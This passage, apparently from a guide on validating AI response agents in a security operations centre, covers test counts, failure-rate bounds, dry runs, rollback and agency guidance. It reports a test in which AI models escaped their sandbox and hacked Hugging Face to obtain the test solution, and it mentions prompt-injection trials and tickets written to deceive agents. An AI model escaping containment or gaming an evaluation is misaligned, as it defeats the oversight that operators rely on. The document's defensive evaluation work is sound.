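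The eight tests check what the playbook does with the answers to its lookups, but not whether those answers are right. When an update to the sign-in system renames "security key" to "passkey", all eight still pass, because the invented sign-ins contain the old value. A test with a fresh record from the live system would catch the error. The eight tests also leave out lookups that fail. If each of the three lookups can return yes, no or nothing, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and an engineer can still test them all.

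Nobody can list every input that might reach an agent that reads tickets, subject lines and browser descriptions. A ten-word note drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words could take 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ forms. Most of them are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too numerous to test.

When there are many possible inputs, testers usually sort them into groups and test one from each. This is justified for the playbook because its code sends every address outside the VPN list down the same branch. A tester could also group help-desk notes, for example into current explanations, explanations of an earlier trip and notes about a different employee. But the model may treat two notes in the same group differently, so a correct response to one is only weak evidence about the others.

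The code around the agent can still have a finite list of test cases. If the "disable account" tool accepts only the account in the alert and requires approval for administrator accounts, its behavior depends on whether the account matches, whether it is an administrator account and whether somebody has approved the call. Those three conditions again require eight tests, and the results hold whatever input the model has received. An engineer can test a verifier like SOCpilot's in the same way. The SOC then knows what the code will block, and needs statistics only for what the agent does within those limits.

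### Dry runs on past alerts

In a dry run, the SOC feeds past alerts to a system whose actions it has switched off. For example, the SOC could run a new version of the Toronto playbook on last year's impossible-travel alerts and count the accounts the playbook would have disabled. If analysts found most of those accounts' sign-ins harmless at the time, one of the playbook's conditions is probably too broad, a problem that invented test cases would not reveal.

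When the SOC tests an agent on a past alert, the records may already contain the answer. By the time of the dry run, the ticket for the Toronto sign-in may include a line such as "employee confirmed it was him". The agent would read the line and close the alert, so the result would not show whether it could judge the sign-in from the evidence available at the time. The SOC therefore has to restore the logs and tickets as they stood when the alert arrived.

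The agent also needs realistic replies to its simulated actions. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, studied MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents look up patient records and order tests or medicines. The benchmark never carries out an order. It only checks that the order is in a readable format and then returns a success message. Agents sent some orders to an address that the real record server would have rejected. In a similar dry run, a response agent could appear to isolate a computer with a command that the live tool would reject.

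Using real tools on an isolated copy of the network avoids this, but the isolation can fail. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their intended environment and onto the internet, then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to obtain the test's solution. OpenAI was measuring maximum hacking ability and had switched off the usual safeguards, so a SOC agent is a much less extreme case. Even so, a SOC should check that its test copy has no route to live systems before giving the agent tools that run commands.

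A SOC can also run the agent alongside its analysts on new alerts, without letting it act. The logs are then current, and the tickets don't yet contain the outcome. The analysts can be wrong too, so somebody has to look into the disagreements instead of counting each one as the agent's mistake.

### Regression tests when the output varies

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check that everything still works. If one of the playbook's 27 tests gives a different result after an edit and nothing else has changed, the edit caused it. An agent, by contrast, may fail a test it passed yesterday even if nobody has edited anything.

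The SOC therefore needs to know how often the old version chooses different actions for the same alert. Suppose the SOC runs the old version twice on 300 past alerts and gets different actions on six of them. If the new version then differs from the old one on 30 alerts, most of the differences probably come from the change, and an analyst can read all 30. If it differs on eight, the change may have had no effect.

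These comparisons should cover the tool calls and their targets, since the wording of an answer almost always varies. Comparing only pass or fail marks can also miss a change. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with two small models at two temperatures. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed an order in at least one run of 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of these tasks, the model placed an order in some runs but not in others. In 28, it ordered something different or recorded a different value or dose.

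In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark gave a failing mark every time, although the orders had changed. The same could happen with two versions of the Toronto agent. If the right response is to close the alert, a version that opens an unnecessary ticket and a version that disables the account both fail, and a report listing only passes and failures would show no difference between them.

The rates may not apply to other agents. The researchers chose small, compressed models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and they claim only that such variation exists and can go unrecorded. With Qwen3 4B at a temperature of 0.05, the orders differed in 3 of the 20 tasks where the model placed orders.

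### How many clean runs are enough

Since no set of tests covers every input, a SOC can only estimate how often the agent fails. Suppose it tests the agent on n alerts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

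(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Eight tests cover every combination of answers for the playbook, but an agent that passes eight runs could still fail on almost one alert in three. To show with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below 1%, the SOC needs 299 runs without a failure, or 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. If one run fails, the SOC needs 473 runs in total to show a rate below 1%.

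The SOC also has to decide what counts as a failure. Locking out an innocent employee and closing the alert for a real attack are different errors, and tests on harmless alerts don't measure how often the second occurs. Showing that both error rates are below 1% takes 299 harmless alerts and 299 attacks. Most SOCs probably don't have that many confirmed account thefts on file, so they would have to stage some.

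The 2,995 test runs would cost about $330 at the 11 cents per alert that Tsegai and colleagues reported for AIDA. Preparing the cases would cost more because someone has to decide the right response to each alert, which would take about 250 hours at five minutes per alert.

A good agent can also fail such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has about a 26% chance of making at least one error in 299 runs. A team might then reword the instructions and test again until the agent passes. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing each test. If the rewording makes no real difference and each test uses new alerts, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The team can avoid this problem by using one set of alerts while making changes and keeping another for a single final test.

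### When the bound is too optimistic

The formula assumes independent runs. Suppose a team has only ten suitable alerts and runs the agent on each one 30 times, for a total of 300 runs. Suppose also that the agent always fails on one kind of alert, which makes up 5% of all alerts, and never fails on the rest. The chance that none of the ten alerts is of that kind is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In that case all 300 runs succeed, and the formula gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate when the true rate is 5%.

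Counting each alert once is fairer, and gives n = 10 and a bound of 26%. LogJack's result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the same limitation. The model issued the planted command in 0 of 160 trials, which would give a bound of 1.9% if the trials were independent. But LogJack ran 32 attacks five times each, and counting each attack once gives a bound of 8.9%.

Even different alerts may resemble each other. A SOC's 299 impossible-travel alerts from one week, for example, could all involve the same conference abroad. Bellibatlu and colleagues used 50 tasks from only five families, so they also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole families. They warn that with two or three families, the result is little more than the range between them.

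The bound also applies only to alerts like those in the test. Suppose the agent fails on 5% of alerts that come with a help-desk note and on no others. If 5% of the test alerts have a note, the overall failure rate is 0.25%, and the agent has a 47% chance of passing all 299 runs. If the company then gives many employees the Canadian mobile connection and half of the alerts come with a note, the failure rate rises tenfold to 2.5% without any change to the agent.

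Attackers choose the input, so a failure rate averaged over ordinary tickets puts no limit on the failure rate for tickets written to deceive the agent. Even an attacker who learns nothing between attempts and succeeds only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Attackers who learn can do much better, as Google DeepMind's experiments with swarms of attacking models showed. A SOC should therefore report adversarial test results separately, along with how many attempts the testers had and whether they could adapt.

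### Repeating, rewording and breaking the test

Testers can look for weaknesses by changing a test in ways that should not change the correct result. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines three such changes: repeating a task, rewording it, and making some of the agent's tool calls fail.

The benchmark has 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In one task, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger named Bob. A program then checks the reservations and passes the agent if Bob has a confirmed seat on the right flight. The steps the agent took and the wording of its answer don't affect the result.

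Light rewording replaced words with synonyms, changed date formats or reordered the requirements. Heavier rewording also paraphrased the request and added irrelevant details or corrections partway through. In runs with faults, 15% to 20% of tool calls timed out, hit a request limit, or returned data that was incomplete, outdated or in a changed format.

Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now about two years old, with two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. Tsegai and colleagues also tested ReAct. Reflexion adds a step where the model reflects on its failures. In the main experiment, Gupta ran every combination twice, for a total of 480 runs per model. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded. The first figure for GPT-4o is calculated from the reported difference between the models.

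| Agent | Original wording | Heavier rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, both designs | 96.9% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o, both designs | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with ReAct | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with Reflexion | 96.3% | 86.3% |

Gemini failed in about 3% of runs at first and in about 12% when only the wording of the request changed. Faults lowered the success rate by 7.5 percentage points with ReAct and by 10 with Reflexion. The lowest success rate was 84%, when heavier rewording and faults were combined. GPT-4o did no better overall, although its runs cost 82 times as much.

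Another 320 runs of Gemini tested the faults by type, with 80 runs for each. The agents succeeded 79 times when calls timed out, 78 times when data was incomplete, 77 times with a mixture of faults and 75 times when they hit request limits. Gupta concludes that request limits do the most harm, and reports that agents sometimes gave up instead of trying again. The results differ by only a few runs, so the order could easily change in a larger test. ReAct's advantage over Reflexion could also change, since it was three runs out of 80 with the heavier rewording.

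Each task was run only twice, but the repeated runs are still informative. In the travel tasks without faults, ReAct succeeded in 87.5% of runs but succeeded both times on only 75% of tasks. No task failed twice, because 12.5% of runs failed and 25% of tasks had at least one failure. Running each task once would therefore have missed about half of the tasks on which the agent was unreliable.

These percentages call for some caution. Five tasks, each run twice at three levels of wording, make 30 runs, and 87.5% of 30 is not a whole number. Gupta also claims that single-run results overstate reliability by 20% to 40%, but the gaps in the reported results are smaller. The benchmark's 1,280 runs are also far from independent, because they cover only 20 tasks.

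The method would suit the Toronto agent well. A tester could keep the facts of the case fixed, write the help-desk note in five ways, and run each version under three conditions: with all tools working, with a ticket search that times out, and with a log search that returns only half the records. Under the last two conditions, the right response might be to open a ticket for an analyst instead of closing the alert. A program would then check which accounts are still active. Twenty basic cases would produce 300 runs, enough to expose many weaknesses, but the runs would cover only 20 sets of facts.

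None of ReliabilityBench's tasks involved security, and none contained text from an attacker.

### Retesting after a model update

A bound on the failure rate applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and settings that the SOC tested. If the model changes, 299 clean runs with the old one provide very little evidence about the new one.

A newer model is often better on average but not in every respect. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, for example, is harder to monitor. A SOC may also have tailored its instructions to the old model's behavior. An instruction that stopped the old model from dismissing alerts too readily could make the new one escalate everything.

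Retesting is easiest if the SOC runs both models on the same alerts. Suppose they disagree on 12 out of 300, and an analyst finds that the old model was right in nine cases and the new one in three. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the new model is worse. The nine new errors are still worth reviewing. If most of them are real attacks that the new model closed, the SOC has a reason to delay the switch, regardless of the totals.

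A SOC that buys access to a model may not control when the model changes. If the agent requests the model by a general name that always refers to the provider's newest version, the model can change without the SOC editing anything. Requesting a specific version prevents this until the provider withdraws that version. Before giving an agent response authority, the SOC should find out how long the provider will keep the version available and how much notice it will give before withdrawing it. If the notice is shorter than retesting takes, the agent should go back to only recommending actions until the tests are complete.

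A SOC that runs an open model on its own servers can use the same model indefinitely, but attackers will continue to improve.

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend evaluating agents throughout development and under changed conditions, including changes to the model, the tools and the resources the agent can reach. They don't specify how much of a test to repeat after an update.

### Approving a change

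When an engineer submits version 8 of the Toronto playbook for approval, the approver can compare it with version 7 and see which rows of the table differ. An approval request for an agent should name the model version, instructions, tools, sampling settings and the sources the agent may read. It should also include test results for that exact combination, because the approver can't tell from a list of edits what effect they will have.

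Some changes never reach the approver. If the help desk adopts a new ticket template, for example, the agent starts reading different text. The SOC can't require approval for every such change, so it has to repeat a sample of its tests at regular intervals.

The approver also decides how much authority the agent gets. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, define each level of authority by three things:

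Aₖ = (Rₖ, Wₖ, Gₖ)

Here Rₖ is the set of tools that only read, Wₖ the set of tools that change something, and Gₖ the set of checks the agent can't bypass. At the lowest level, the Toronto agent could search logs and tickets, and Wₖ would be empty. At the next, Wₖ would contain "disable account", and Gₖ would require a person's approval for every call. At a third level, the tools would stay the same, but Gₖ would require approval only for administrators' accounts.

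Each step up should require more evidence. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for those that change systems. Bilal and colleagues also use a staged release, in which a change first applies to a small part of the system and operators reverse it if certain warning signs appear.

A staged release takes a long time to produce evidence about rare errors. If a SOC gets 20 impossible-travel alerts a day and sends one of them to the new agent, it needs 299 days to collect the 299 cases required for a 1% bound on the error rate. If it sends all 20, it needs 15 days for that bound and 150 days for a bound of 0.1%. A staged release limits the damage from a serious fault that shows up early, but it can't replace testing beforehand.

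### Undoing a change

Returning to version 7 of the playbook restores the old logic at once. The SOC can also search the log for every run of version 8 that reached the last row to find all the accounts it may need to unlock.

To roll back an agent, the SOC has to restore its instructions, tools, settings and model together. If the agent keeps notes from earlier incidents, the faulty version may have stored wrong conclusions in them. The restored version would read these as established facts, so the SOC needs to be able to delete notes by date.

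The agent's actions are harder to undo than the playbook's because they vary more. Every run of the playbook's last row has the same two effects, but an agent with a dozen tools may disable an account in one incident, block an address in another and delete a mailbox rule in a third. Each tool that changes something therefore needs its own procedure for reversing the change, and a tool without one should require approval. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and keeping versions so that operators can return to known good behavior.

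The SOC can also keep the old playbook available as a fallback, so that engineers can send impossible-travel alerts to it again within minutes if the agent starts to misbehave. But somebody has to keep updating the unused playbook, or it will still be looking for the old term "security key" when the SOC needs it.

### Periodic exercises

An exercise with a real test account finds practical problems that tests with invented inputs miss, such as an expired credential that the playbook needs to disable accounts, or an approver for administrator lockouts who doesn't answer at three in the morning. These problems affect playbooks and agents alike.

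Staff who work with an agent also need to practice for its failures. In one exercise, the agent might stop working during an incident, leaving analysts to investigate by hand. In another, it might confidently recommend the wrong action. According to New Business, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organizations to cover agent failure, misuse and loss of control in their response plans.

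Exercises can also measure how often approvers let wrong proposals through. The SOC could mix wrong proposals in with the real ones, such as a request to disable "pshah" on an alert for "pshaw", and block them from running even if approved. If the approvers reject all 20 planted proposals, the formula gives an upper bound of about 14% on the share they would let through. This assumes that they don't know about the exercise and that they judge each request independently.

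### What official bodies recommend

Guidance on automated response predates agents and already allows playbooks to act alone. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, separates recommendations, which organizations should follow, from considerations, which they should think about. It lists automatic containment, such as quarantining malicious software or moving an infected computer to an isolated network, as a consideration. It recommends allowing staff to choose and carry out containment by hand, instead of or in addition to the automatic measures. NIST takes the same approach to removing an attacker, which can include disabling breached accounts.

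The last row of the Toronto playbook therefore fits NIST's advice as long as analysts can also disable accounts themselves. NIST gives exercises and tests a high priority for incident response, and notes that organizations can test their procedures periodically to verify their accuracy. But its entries on containment and removal don't mention language models or set a test that automated actions must pass. NIST also describes playbooks as steps for people to perform.

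In its guidance on SOAR, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) states that automated actions can complement human responders but do not replace them, and that neither a SIEM nor a SOAR platform is a "set and forget" tool. Petri's *CISA Releases Strategic Guidance to Strengthen SIEM and SOAR Deployment* lists performance testing among the points the agencies stress. CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.

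The most detailed official advice on agents that can act is the guidance that ASD's ACSC, CISA, the NCSC and other agencies jointly published on May 1, 2026. The agencies recommend trying agents in an isolated environment before deployment, having testers attack them, and including unusual situations in the tests. They also suggest collecting several responses to the same prompt to show the full range of an agent's behavior, which is a step towards the repeated runs described above.

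The agencies are firmer about approval. They say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval, and that the agent must have approval before taking any high-impact action. When a situation is uncertain, the agent should by default stop and pass it to a person. In its July 2026 statement, the Australian Signals Directorate added that organizations should be able to review an agent's actions and reverse them where necessary, and should increase the agent's autonomy only as their confidence in the safeguards grows.

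NIST is also preparing sets of security controls for AI systems, and its proposed use cases include single agents and groups of agents.

The joint guidance's advice on evaluation doesn't give a SOC a minimum number of runs or an acceptable failure rate. The agencies acknowledge that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, which can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Yet they want organizations to use continuous evaluation to decide when to give an agent more autonomy.

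The two positions are compatible if evaluation isn't the only safeguard. The agencies advise organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritize reversibility and containing risk over efficiency. A SOC that followed this advice might let the Toronto agent disable ordinary accounts after a few hundred clean runs, because an analyst can re-enable them. It would still require approval for disabling administrator accounts or the account that runs the payroll, however many tests the agent had passed.
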